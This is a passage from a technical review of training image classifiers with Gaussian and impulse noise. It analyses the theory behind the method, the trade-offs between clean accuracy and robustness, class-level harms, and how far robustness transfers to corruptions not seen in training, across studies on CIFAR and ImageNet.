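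The trace can hide curvature in larger models. If the loss curves upwards in one direction and equally downwards in another, the two cancel and the trace is zero. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2026), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, instead study the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian, which are its curvatures along a special set of perpendicular directions. Squaring the eigenvalues prevents cancellation. Their theorem concerns the features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. Let ρ be the probability that Gaussian noise moves an image's features by no more than a distance r. Then

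$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \le \frac{8}{\sigma^4}\Big(\rho\,B^2 r^2 + 4(1-\rho)K^2\Big)$$

where B is the length of the largest weight vector in the final scoring layer and K is a limit on the size of the scores. If noise hardly moves the features, the loss cannot curve much. A converse inequality shows that noise cannot change the features and the loss greatly if both the curvature and the slope are small.

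The proof treats the loss as exactly quadratic around the image, and the bound can be very loose. With σ = 0.1, K = 10 and a 1% chance that the features move further than r, the second term alone allows a sum of 320,000. In the logistic example, the sum is 0.786², or about 0.62. The theorem also assumes stable features and does not prove that ordinary noise training produces them. To produce them, Nguyen and colleagues use a special loss that pulls the features of clean images towards the centre of their class, pushes the class centres away from the decision boundaries, and pulls noisy copies towards the same centres. They compute the centres from clean images only, because the network may misclassify noisy ones early in training. Networks trained this way with Gaussian noise alone also performed better than their baselines on partly covered and low-resolution images.

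### Impulse noise and a disputed penalty

Impulse noise with probability p changes a pixel value xᵢ by p(½ − xᵢ) on average, and the squared change averages p(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²). Wiemann and colleagues substitute these into the Taylor expansion and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell(x+\delta)] \approx \ell(x) + p\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_i\right)\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} + \frac{p}{2}\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_i + x_i^2\right)H_{ii}$$

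Unlike the Gaussian version, this formula has a first-order term, because the noise does not average to zero. It also omits products of different pixels, whose average is p²(½ − xᵢ)(½ − xⱼ). Wiemann and colleagues justify the omission by noting that p² is smaller than p, and add that the products vanish for large batches. Neither reason is convincing at p = 0.65, the strongest noise they use. At that level p² is 0.42, and a CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million such products but only 3,072 squared terms. A larger batch reduces random variation around the products' average, but the products do not vanish because that average is not zero.

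They interpret the first-order term as Jacobian regularisation, a penalty on large input gradients, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the term is at most p‖½ − x‖‖∇ℓ‖, which shrinks with the gradient. But training minimises the term itself, not this upper bound, and the term can be negative, so minimising it does not necessarily shrink the gradient.

A logistic classifier with a single white pixel, x = 1, makes the problem visible. Suppose p = 0.1 and the margin is 1, and compare a weight of +2, where brightness supports the correct class, with a weight of −2, where brightness counts against it. (The constant b differs to keep the margin at 1.)

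| | Weight +2 | Weight −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the input gradient of the loss | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz limit | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| First-order term | +0.027 | −0.027 |
| Exact change in average loss | +0.050 | −0.013 |

When the weight is −2, impulse noise that turns the pixel black lowers the loss because it removes evidence against the correct answer. A steeper gradient in that direction would make the first-order term more negative, so the term would lower the loss further instead of penalizing the gradient. The term also averages to zero for any network whose predicted probabilities match the true class frequencies, no matter how large its Jacobian is.

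A simpler interpretation is loss of contrast. The first-order term is approximately the change in loss when every pixel moves a fraction p of the way towards mid-grey. The average noisy image is exactly this faded picture, x̄ = (1 − p)x + p/2. Expanding around x̄ instead of x removes both the first-order term and the troublesome products:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell(x+\delta)] \approx \ell(\bar{x}) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i v_i\, H_{ii}(\bar{x})$$

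where vᵢ = p(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²) − p²(½ − xᵢ)² is the variance of the noisy pixel. Impulse noise therefore acts like training on a low-contrast picture with added zero-mean noise. The Gauss–Newton argument turns the curvature term into a penalty on input gradients, just as it does for Gaussian noise. For small p, the penalty has twice as much weight on black and white pixels as on mid-grey ones. This supports Wiemann and colleagues' view that impulse noise mainly reduces sensitivity to extreme pixel values, though by a different route. The lower error rates they measured do not depend on either interpretation.

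### Where the expansion fails

The expansion is accurate when noise changes the scores only a little. In logistic regression the typical change is σ‖w‖, so large weights can make the expansion inaccurate even when σ is small. The table extends the earlier example.

| ‖w‖ | σ | Margin | Clean loss plus penalty | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.407 |
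| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.706 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.886 | 1.295 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.873 |

The last row multiplies all the weights of the original example by ten, including b. The classifier makes the same decisions but with almost complete confidence, so the loss is nearly flat around the clean image and the formula predicts almost no penalty. But the noise often moves the image across the decision boundary, where a confident mistake produces a large loss. An engineer who trained with the formula instead of the noise could make the penalty disappear by enlarging the weights, even though the same change more than doubles the average loss with real noise.

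Sharp corners cause a similar failure. The hinge loss, common in older classifiers, is max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for any margin m above 1. At a margin of 1.5, its value, slope and curvature are all zero, so the expansion predicts that noise has no effect. But if noise shifts the margin by a standard normal amount, the exact average loss is 0.198. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) avoids the expansion by replacing each training example with a cloud of noisy versions and minimising the expected hinge loss over the cloud. ReLU networks also have many corners, and strong noise can move an image across several of them, to where the Jacobian at the original image no longer applies.

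Clipping also changes the Gaussian expansion, because it raises the average value of a black pixel by about 0.4σ. This adds a term proportional to σ, which is larger than the σ² penalty when the noise is weak enough. The effect matters most for images with large areas of pure black or white, such as scanned digits.

Yuan and colleagues train with α-stable noise, a family that includes Gaussian noise at α = 2 and produces more frequent extreme values as α falls. For any α below 2, the variance is infinite, so an expansion in σ² has no meaning. Clipping the pixel values to 0–1 makes the variance finite again but leaves many of them at the limits, about a third when α fell below 0.5.

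### Very heavy noise and class averages

The effect of very heavy noise is easier to analyze by starting from pure noise and treating the picture as a small disturbance. Tahmassebpur and colleagues used this approach to explain why their networks could still classify digits and clothing after training on images with most of the pixels replaced.

Their calculation uses a known result about extremely wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, training with squared loss becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts from the training labels using a fixed measure of similarity between images. When the training images are almost pure noise, any two of them are about equally similar, so the network has no reason to treat one differently from another. A test image still overlaps slightly with what is left of the picture in each training image. Adding up these overlaps within a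 class gives the overlap with the class average, or centroid. The network therefore chooses the class i with the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\,\big(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k - \bar{x}_k\big)$$

where d is the number of pixels, x̄ⁱ is the average clean training image of class i and x̄ is the average over all classes. The rule contains only clean averages, although the network never received a clean training image. The number of layers, the type of unit and the kind of noise affect the size of the scores but not the rule.

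The derivation assumes infinite width, squared loss, many pixels, independent noise and a small surviving share of the picture, 1 − p. Tahmassebpur and colleagues also shift and scale every image to mean zero and variance one. Without this step, the sign of the scores is not guaranteed, and a network could in principle select the least similar average.

To test the rule, they trained networks with 2,048 units per layer on 4,000 images from each of three datasets. They replaced between 90% and 100% of the pixels and kept the noise fixed during training. For each replacement rate, they made 20 noisy datasets and trained ten networks on each. A model based on the centroid rule, with three constants fitted to the outputs at p = 0.97, closely matched the networks' accuracy. Below about p = 0.9, the networks began to deviate from the model. Near p = 0.9, smaller networks trained with cross-entropy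 on ordinary pixel values were also about as accurate as a centroid classifier.

The theory also predicts how much data heavy noise requires. The ratio of useful signal to random variation in the scores should grow in proportion to

$$(1-p)^2 \times d \times \frac{N}{C}$$

where N is the number of training images and C the number of classes. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 cuts the first factor to about a eleventh, so keeping the same ratio would take about eleven times as many images. At p = 0.97, the researchers varied the number of images from 1,000 to 4,000 and enlarged the digits from 28 to as many as 64 pixels across. If the prediction were exact, the logarithm of the ratio would rise by 1 for each unit increase in the logarithm of N × d. The measured slope was 1.03.

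They obtained similar results with Gaussian noise, mixing a share 1 − p of the picture with a share p of noise of equal variance. At p = 0.9, the noise in the mixture has nine times the standard deviation of the picture. For the red channel of CIFAR-10, whose standard deviation is about 0.2, this corresponds to adding noise with σ of about 1.8 without clipping, more than three times the strongest setting that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tried.

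## Strength, share and timing of the noise, and the effect on clean accuracy

Engineers usually want a classifier that can classify grainy pictures and stay accurate on clean ones, so they rarely train on noise so heavy that only class averages remain. How much accuracy the classifier loses on clean pictures depends on how strong the noise is, how many images receive it, and when in training it appears.

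### How noise hides fine detail

Suppose two bird species are equally common and look identical except for one marking, and a classifier knows exactly what both look like. If the marking changes k greyscale pixels by c each, the two clean images are a distance D = c√k apart. Once Gaussian noise covers the image, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

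where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t.

With c = 0.1, a wing patch of 400 pixels gives D = 2, and an eye ring of 9 pixels gives D = 0.3. At σ = 0.05, the best classifier almost never confuses the species by either marking. At σ = 0.1, it still almost never errs when the species differ in the wing patch, but it misclassifies 7% of birds that differ only in the eye ring. At σ = 0.5, the error is 2% for the wing patch and 38% for the eye ring, which is not much better than guessing.

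A network trained only on images with σ = 0.5 noise therefore gains little by learning about eye rings, even though they are clearly visible in clean test images. This is underfitting, because the network fails to learn a useful pattern in the original training images.

Ford and colleagues measured the effect of training with noise on an Inception v3 network, using ImageNet. During training, they drew each image's noise strength at random between zero and a maximum.

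| Maximum σ | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Noisy training accuracy | Noisy test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 75.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 75.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% | 85.7% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 65.2% | 54.0% |

Weak noise lowered clean test accuracy by 0.4 points, and the strongest noise lowered it by 3.5. Accuracy on the clean training images fell twice as far, by 6.9 points, which suggests underfitting, because an overfitted network would have kept its high training accuracy. The loss in test accuracy is modest for such visible grain. Rusak and colleagues got their best corruption results on ImageNet with σ of about 0.5.

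Lopes and colleagues tested which details these networks lose by adding wave patterns of varying fineness to the images and measuring how the first layer responded. After training with strong Gaussian noise, the first layer largely ignored the finest patterns. These networks also did poorly on images reduced to only their fine detail.

Their results on object detection, which requires a network to locate objects as well as name them, fit this explanation. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole training image lowered the precision score from 15.6 to 13.1 for small objects, a relative loss of 16%, and from 48.3 to 44.0 for large objects, a relative loss of 9%.

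### Patch Gaussian's trade-off

Patch Gaussian adds noise only within a random square, so most training images keep some fine detail. The table compares it with ordinary Gaussian noise. The mCE values are relative to a network trained without noise, which is ResNet-50 for both ImageNet networks.

| Network and dataset | Measure | No noise | Gaussian | Patch Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 96.2% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
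| | mCE | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 76.4% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| | mCE | 1.000 | 0.898 | 0.872 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| | mCE | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.736 |

On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian improved both measures. Its mCE without the three noise corruptions was still 0.858, compared with 0.995 for ordinary Gaussian noise, which was almost the same as with no noise. For ResNet-50, the corresponding values were 0.969 and 0.991.

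ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy, although the paper's title promises robustness "without sacrificing accuracy". The size of this loss partly reflects how Lopes and colleagues chose their settings. They set a minimum clean accuracy for each network and took the most robust setting that met it. For ResNet-50 the minimum was 76.0%, the same as its accuracy in the table. A higher minimum would presumably have given a smaller loss and less robustness. Ordinary Gaussian noise never reached the minimum on CIFAR-10 or with ResNet-50, so in those cases they reported its most accurate setting, with σ drawn from 0 to 0.1.

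ResNet-200, a much deeper network, lost no clean accuracy with either method at the chosen settings. Raising the maximum σ of ordinary noise from 0.1 to 0.2 cut its accuracy to 78.1%. Lopes and colleagues conclude that Patch Gaussian improves clean accuracy when the network is large relative to the dataset. The evidence for this on ImageNet is weak, since ResNet-200's gain of 0.1 points is 50 images out of 50,000.

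### The generalisation gap in noise

Training on noisy images does not guarantee good accuracy, even on new images with the same type and strength of noise. Ford and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several noise strengths and tested each network at its training strength.

| σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 points |
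| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6 points |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.4 points |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.2 points |

The noise was new each time, so the network could not memorise it, but it could still memorise the photographs underneath, each of which it received 200 times. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically well over 10 apart in ℓ2 distance, so by the formula above, noise with σ = 0.15 almost never makes one look like the other. The network can therefore easily recognise a training photograph through the noise, but deciding whether a new one shows a cat or a dog may depend on much smaller differences, which the noise hides.

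Training on more photographs might close this gap, but adding more noisy copies of the same photographs will not. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the gap was 15 points with a maximum σ of 0.1 and only 11 points with 0.8. The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet pictures are also larger, and the same noise obscures them less.

The errors were spread across many images. A network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified about 40% of the CIFAR-10 test images in at least 0.1% of noise draws.

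### How many images need noise

A fairly small share of noisy images may be enough. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images corrupted. They used three strengths each of Gaussian noise, impulse noise and blur, and repeated every experiment ten times. They tested the networks on clean images and on a test set in which every image had the corruption being studied.

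The benefit was largest for strong impulse noise, with p = 0.2. A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of the noisy test images correctly. With 10 to 20% of the training images corrupted, accuracy rose to about 91%, and corrupting more of them added little. Accuracy on clean images was about 92% after training with the weakest impulse noise and 91% with the strongest.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 hardly affected clean accuracy at any share. Clean accuracy fell at σ = 0.3 and 0.5, and fell further as the share grew. Training at σ = 0.5 still helped on equally noisy test images, but accuracy there stayed below what networks reached with weaker noise.

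With impulse noise, the loss on clean test images rose as the share of noisy training images grew, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues attribute the higher loss to overfitting to noisy features. Lower confidence in correct answers would also explain it, since loss penalises low confidence even when the answer is right, and this explanation fits the small drop in accuracy better. Even so, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 91% means about an eighth more mistakes.

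A small share of noisy images can have a large effect, probably because they account for most of the loss. Suppose that partway through training the average loss is 0.05 on clean images and 3 on noisy ones. If 10% of the images are noisy, they contribute 0.3 to the overall average and the clean images contribute 0.045. Training then mainly reduces the loss on noisy images until the network can classify them well.

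In this study, the 10% share meant 4,500 noisy images in ten easily distinguished classes, and the test noise matched the training noise. A smaller dataset or classes that are harder to tell apart might need a different share, so 10% is not a general rule.

### When to add the noise

Wiemann and colleagues alternated clean and noisy passes through the data instead of mixing clean and noisy images in the same pass. They first compared schedules on CIFAR-100, which has photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. They used heavy noise that gave each pixel value a 65% chance of being replaced by black or white.

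- With constant noise, the network could not make use of fine detail.
- With noise that faded steadily, the regularising effect wore off late in training.
- A curriculum that began with clean images and switched to noisy ones did not reach good accuracy on clean images.
- The reverse order lost much of its robustness after the noise stopped.
- Ten clean passes followed by five noisy ones, repeated throughout, gave the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy test images, and beat training on clean images alone.

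They suggest that each burst of noise pushes the network out of a poor solution, and that the clean passes then restore the fine detail. However, the comparison omitted an obvious alternative, which is to mix clean and noisy images within a pass, as the German Aerospace Center study did. The stopping point also matters, because clean accuracy dropped sharply for a short time whenever the noise returned, while the best accuracy on noisy images came from stopping during a noisy phase.

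In their main experiments, they used one noisy pass after every five clean ones. They trained a Wide ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), on ImageNet. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, while a ViT cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another. In the table, mCE is a plain average error, and the ranges are standard errors from five runs.

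| Network and dataset | Measure | No noise | Gaussian | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Clean error | 25.7 ± 0.3% | 24.9 ± 0.3% | 24.8 ± 0.4% |
| | mCE | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 47.5 ± 0.4 | 49.3 ± 0.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Clean error | 25.8 ± 0.1% | 25.5 ± 0.2% | 25.1 ± 0.2% |
| | mCE | 89.1 ± 0.2 | 88.2 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 0.1 |
| ViT, ImageNet | Clean error | 20.1 ± 0.3% | 19.5 ± 0.2% | 20.0 ± 0.2% |
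| | mCE | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 66.1 ± 0.1 | 67.7 ± 0.3 |

The gains in clean accuracy are small. On CIFAR-100, the 0.8-point gain with Gaussian noise is about twice its standard error of 0.4, so it could be due to chance. The 5.1-point improvement in mCE is about nine times its standard error. The most convincing clean result on ImageNet is ResNet50's 0.7-point gain with impulse noise, which is about three times its standard error.

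The corruption scores on ImageNet are harder to trust. ResNet50's error without noise training was 89.1%, but Rusak and colleagues measured about 61% for a standard ResNet50 on the same benchmark. Error rose from 25.8% on clean images to 82.6% at the mildest severity. Corruption alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, which might come from a mismatch in how the program prepared the test images. The gain from noise may still be real, but a network with a normal baseline could gain more or less.

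On ImageNet, ResNet50 generally did better with impulse noise and the ViT with Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues argue that impulse noise stops a convolutional network from relying on individual pixels, while Gaussian noise makes a transformer attend more to local detail. The CIFAR-100 results only partly support this. Impulse noise gave the Wide ResNet, which is also convolutional, slightly lower clean error, but Gaussian noise gave it lower mCE in all five comparisons. Four of those comparisons combined the noise with another training method. The wrong noise can also reduce clean accuracy, as when combining impulse noise with Cutout raised the ViT's clean error from 19.9% to 20.3%.

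They also varied the number of clean passes between noisy ones on CIFAR-100.

| Clean passes between noisy ones | Clean error, Gaussian | mCE, Gaussian | Clean error, impulse | mCE, impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always noisy) | 43.4% | 50.7 | 42.0% | 56.0 |
| 1 | 28.3% | 42.3 | 25.3% | 48.8 |
| 2 | 26.0% | 43.9 | 25.3% | 49.0 |
| 5 | 25.0% | 46.3 | 24.9% | 50.4 |
| 10 | 24.9% | 47.5 | 25.4% | 51.3 |
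| 50 | 25.6% | 52.2 | 25.6% | 52.8 |
| No noise | 25.7% | 52.6 | 25.7% | 52.6 |

For Gaussian noise, the lowest clean error and the lowest mCE came from different settings. Alternating single clean and noisy passes cut mCE by 10 points but raised clean error by 2.6. Constant noise was worse than alternating on both measures.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The main Gaussian results match the table's row for ten clean passes, not five, and the table counts the five-pass setting as 20 noisy passes in 100, which is one in five instead of one in six. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern.

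The improvement in clean accuracy also depends on a second technique, gradient scaling. The gradient, which determines each change to the weights, can become much larger when noise suddenly returns late in training. Wiemann and colleagues therefore multiplied each noisy update by

$$f \times \frac{\text{average gradient length in the last clean pass}}{\text{gradient length on the noisy batch}}$$

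with f = 0.4, so that noisy steps were less than half as long as clean ones at the same learning rate. Without the scaling, clean error was 27.6% with Gaussian noise and 26.0% with impulse noise, both worse than training without noise. Yet mCE improved further, to 43.1 and 47.2. Setting f to 2.0 with Gaussian noise gave results between these extremes, with a clean error of 26.9% and an mCE of 43.5. Adjusting f thus trades clean accuracy against robustness, much as changing the noise strength does.

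### Harm to particular classes

A small change in average accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun showed this with random cropping, which keeps part of a training image and enlarges it. They trained ResNet50 on ImageNet and gradually allowed smaller crops, down to 8% of the picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%, and on academic gowns from 62% to 40% (averages over 20 runs).

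They also tested, for each class, the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. They could reject it at 99% confidence for 26 of the 1,000 classes, whereas chance alone would produce about ten rejections at most.

Cropping harmed some classes while helping others, partly because the same crop can preserve one label and destroy another. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also had this mixed effect, even though it does not alter the images. Noise augmentation both alters the images and acts like a penalty, so it could plausibly cause harm either way.

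Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that some of the apparent harm from augmentation came from ambiguous labels. Stronger cropping raised ResNet50's average accuracy from 74.65% to 76.79% but lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 59.11% to 53.93%. Many pictures in those classes had more than one reasonable label, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When the researchers accepted any reasonable label, the loss shrank from about five points to about one.

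The remaining harm came largely from overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, and training on it with the label "car" teaches the network to call wheels cars. To protect the wheel class, an engineer therefore has to crop cars less. Balestriero and colleagues had instead removed cropping from the harmed classes, and in a repeat of that method, accuracy on those 50 classes fell to 43.02%. Kirichenko and colleagues weakened the cropping for 50 classes to which the network was wrongly assigning other classes' images. This raised accuracy on the harmed classes to 56.34% and left average accuracy across all classes almost unchanged at 76.68%.

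*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) finds similar effects for augmentation methods that blend training images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures on five datasets how much augmentation widens the range of accuracy between classes.

This evidence comes from cropping, colour changes and blending rather than added noise, but noise could cause the same kind of overlap. If noise hides the eye ring that distinguishes two bird species, their images look alike but keep different labels, and the network may come to favour one species. Kirichenko and colleagues examined confusions in the worst-affected classes and found that about 53% were between similar categories, such as frying pans and woks.

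They recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting the images of each class that are misclassified and the images wrongly assigned to it. The German Aerospace Center study gives accuracy by class only for networks trained on clean images. Their accuracy ranged from 83.7% for cats to 96.5% for cars. With ten equally large classes, a one-point fall in average accuracy could come from a one-point fall in every class or a ten-point fall in a single class.

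## Does noise training help against corruptions it did not include?

Training a network with Gaussian noise makes it better at classifying pictures with Gaussian noise. That alone is of limited use, because blur, haze and compression also degrade pictures, and nobody can list every fault in advance. Between 2018 and 2020, three research groups tested whether noise training also helps against other corruptions. One found almost no benefit, one found both gains and losses, and one found that the benefit carried over surprisingly well.

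### Three studies, three answers

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared networks with people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. They trained each ResNet50 network from scratch on one type of distortion, using 16 broad ImageNet classes such as dog, car and chair. Each network beat the human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people. The group also trained networks on every distortion except one. When they left out either type of noise, accuracy on it was only 11–14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

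Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ was drawn between 0 and 0.4. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on reduced contrast. The average leaves out Gaussian noise but includes shot and impulse noise, which are very similar to it. Accuracy on those two rose by more than 28 points. Over the nine other corruptions they could test this way, average accuracy rose by only 3 points, from 46.4% to 49.4%.

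Rusak and colleagues reported the most favourable result. Training with noise at σ = 0.5 raised ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. When the three noise corruptions were excluded from the test, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. Training with speckle noise raised overall accuracy to 46.4% after only ten passes through the data.

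The three experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Ford and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet50, 16 classes | Inception v3, 1,000 classes | ResNet50, 1,000 classes |
| Starting weights | Random | Random | Already trained on clean ImageNet |
| Images given noise | All | All | Half of each batch |
| Noise strength | Up to 95% of pixels replaced, for salt-and-pepper noise | σ from 0 to 0.4 | σ = 0.5 |
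| Main test images | Distorted at intermediate levels | Corrupted in memory | Public JPEG files |

### Which differences matter

The networks tested by Geirhos and colleagues most likely failed because the noise was very heavy, an explanation that Rusak and colleagues also suggest. The uniform noise was especially hard because the program first converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) got a very different result in a similar experiment with milder corruptions, reported in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could generate. When they left out impulse noise, accuracy on it was still 90.2%, compared with 54.3% after training on clean images. The training set still contained shot and speckle noise, so robustness can transfer between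 types of noise when the noise is moderate.

The choice between Inception v3 and ResNet50 does not explain the gap between the other two studies. When Rusak and colleagues repeated their experiment with Inception v3 and σ = 0.4, accuracy on the public files rose from 41.6% to 49.5%. Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 improved only from 38.8% to 42.7% on the same files.

However, most of this difference comes from the noise corruptions. On compressed images with Gaussian noise, Rusak and colleagues' network reached 60.8% and Ford and colleagues' network 40.3%. On the 12 corruptions that do not involve noise, the average gains were quite close, at 4.9 points for Rusak and colleagues and 4.0 for Ford and colleagues, although the two groups describe their findings very differently.

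Fine-tuning, or continuing to train an already trained network, probably accounts for part of what remains. Rusak and colleagues also trained ResNet50 with noise from scratch, for 120 passes over the training data, and got worse results. They did not separately test how much the clean half of each batch contributed to robustness.

Among ResNet50 models fine-tuned at a series of fixed noise strengths, accuracy peaked at about σ = 0.5, both on the whole ImageNet-C benchmark and without its noise corruptions. This is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The best strength on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, was also about 0.5.

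They also drew σ at random from the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses. The resulting network was better on Gaussian noise (67% instead of 58%) but worse on the corruptions without noise (45.2% instead of 47.1%). Ford and colleagues drew σ evenly between 0 and 0.4, so half of their training images had noise weaker than 0.2, which may have limited how much the training helped against other corruptions.

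The next table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on each corruption. Yin and colleagues used ResNet50 but chose σ the same way Ford and colleagues did.

| Corruption | Ford and colleagues, in memory | Yin and colleagues, in memory | Rusak and colleagues, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +27.2 | +24.6 | +29 |
| Shot noise | +28.8 | +25.3 | +32 |
| Impulse noise | +28.4 | +25.8 | +33 |
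| Frosted glass | +13.0 | +10.3 | +11 |
| Pixelation | +9.0 | +3.5 | +10 |
| JPEG compression | +7.4 | +3.7 | +9 |
| Elastic distortion | +4.8 | +3.6 | +5 |
| Defocus blur | +3.1 | +2.7 | +8 |
| Zoom blur | +1.4 | −0.1 | +6 |
| Brightness | +0.2 | −2.9 | 0 |
| Contrast | −6.2 | −8.7 | 0 |
| Fog | −6.0 | −9.8 | −2 |
| Average without noise | +3.0 | +0.3 | +5.2 |

For Yin and colleagues' ResNet50, the losses on fog, contrast and brightness cancel almost all the gains outside the noise group.

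Saving test images as JPEG files makes some of these losses look smaller. In fog, it cut the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' clean-trained network from 60.0% to 52.4%, but cut the noise-trained network's accuracy only from 54.0% to 52.3%, so noise training seemed to do no harm on the JPEG images. The same happened with contrast. Rusak and colleagues tested only on JPEG files, so the small losses they found for fog and contrast may understate the losses on uncompressed images.

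### A network that failed on compressed noise

JPEG compression can also sharply reduce a network's robustness to the noise it was trained on. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise (σ = 0.38) when the program added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the public JPEG files with the same noise. In one example, the network labelled a noisy image of a space shuttle correctly with 99% confidence, but labelled the compressed version, which looks almost the same to people, a submarine with 52% confidence.

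The training images had often included noise this strong, but not noise that had then been compressed. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, whereas JPEG compression discards some of the finest patterns within small blocks of pixels, so the errors in neighbouring pixels become related. The network had apparently learned to cope with independent errors rather than with noise in general.

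This failure is not inevitable, since Rusak and colleagues' Inception v3 averaged about 61% accuracy on the compressed Gaussian noise over all five severities. It is unclear which part of their training made the difference. A test on freshly generated noise can be badly misleading if the pictures in use will be compressed, as most photographs are.

### Frequency and the losses on fog and contrast

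Yin and colleagues explain the pattern of gains and losses in terms of frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures the high frequencies first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on the low ones.

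A network that no longer needs high frequencies after noise training should cope better with blur, which removes them, but worse with fog and reduced contrast, which mainly alter low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to test images, always with the same ℓ2 norm, and recorded the error at each frequency. The network trained on clean images was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. When they added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, the clean-trained network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

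They also trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with filters in front of it. A filter that removed high frequencies raised accuracy on frosted glass from 41.9% to 60.0% but lowered it on fog from 57.2% to 40.3%. A filter that removed low frequencies raised accuracy on fog to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it on noise. This is good evidence for the frequency account, because the training used no noise. On CIFAR-10, however, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on every corruption.

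Noise training can severely reduce accuracy on some CIFAR-10 corruptions. Ford and colleagues' network, trained with σ of at most 0.1, classified 19.4% of images correctly at the harshest contrast setting, compared with 85.7% for the clean-trained network. In the thickest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 38.0%. Average accuracy can hide such losses. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, it rose from 77.3% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, but mCE relative to the clean-trained network barely improved, from 100 to 98.3. The clean-trained network made few errors in fog, so the increase from 10% to 28% had a large effect on mCE.

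Frequency does not fully explain which corruptions noise training helps against. Yin and colleagues trained a network with "fog noise", low-frequency random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest.

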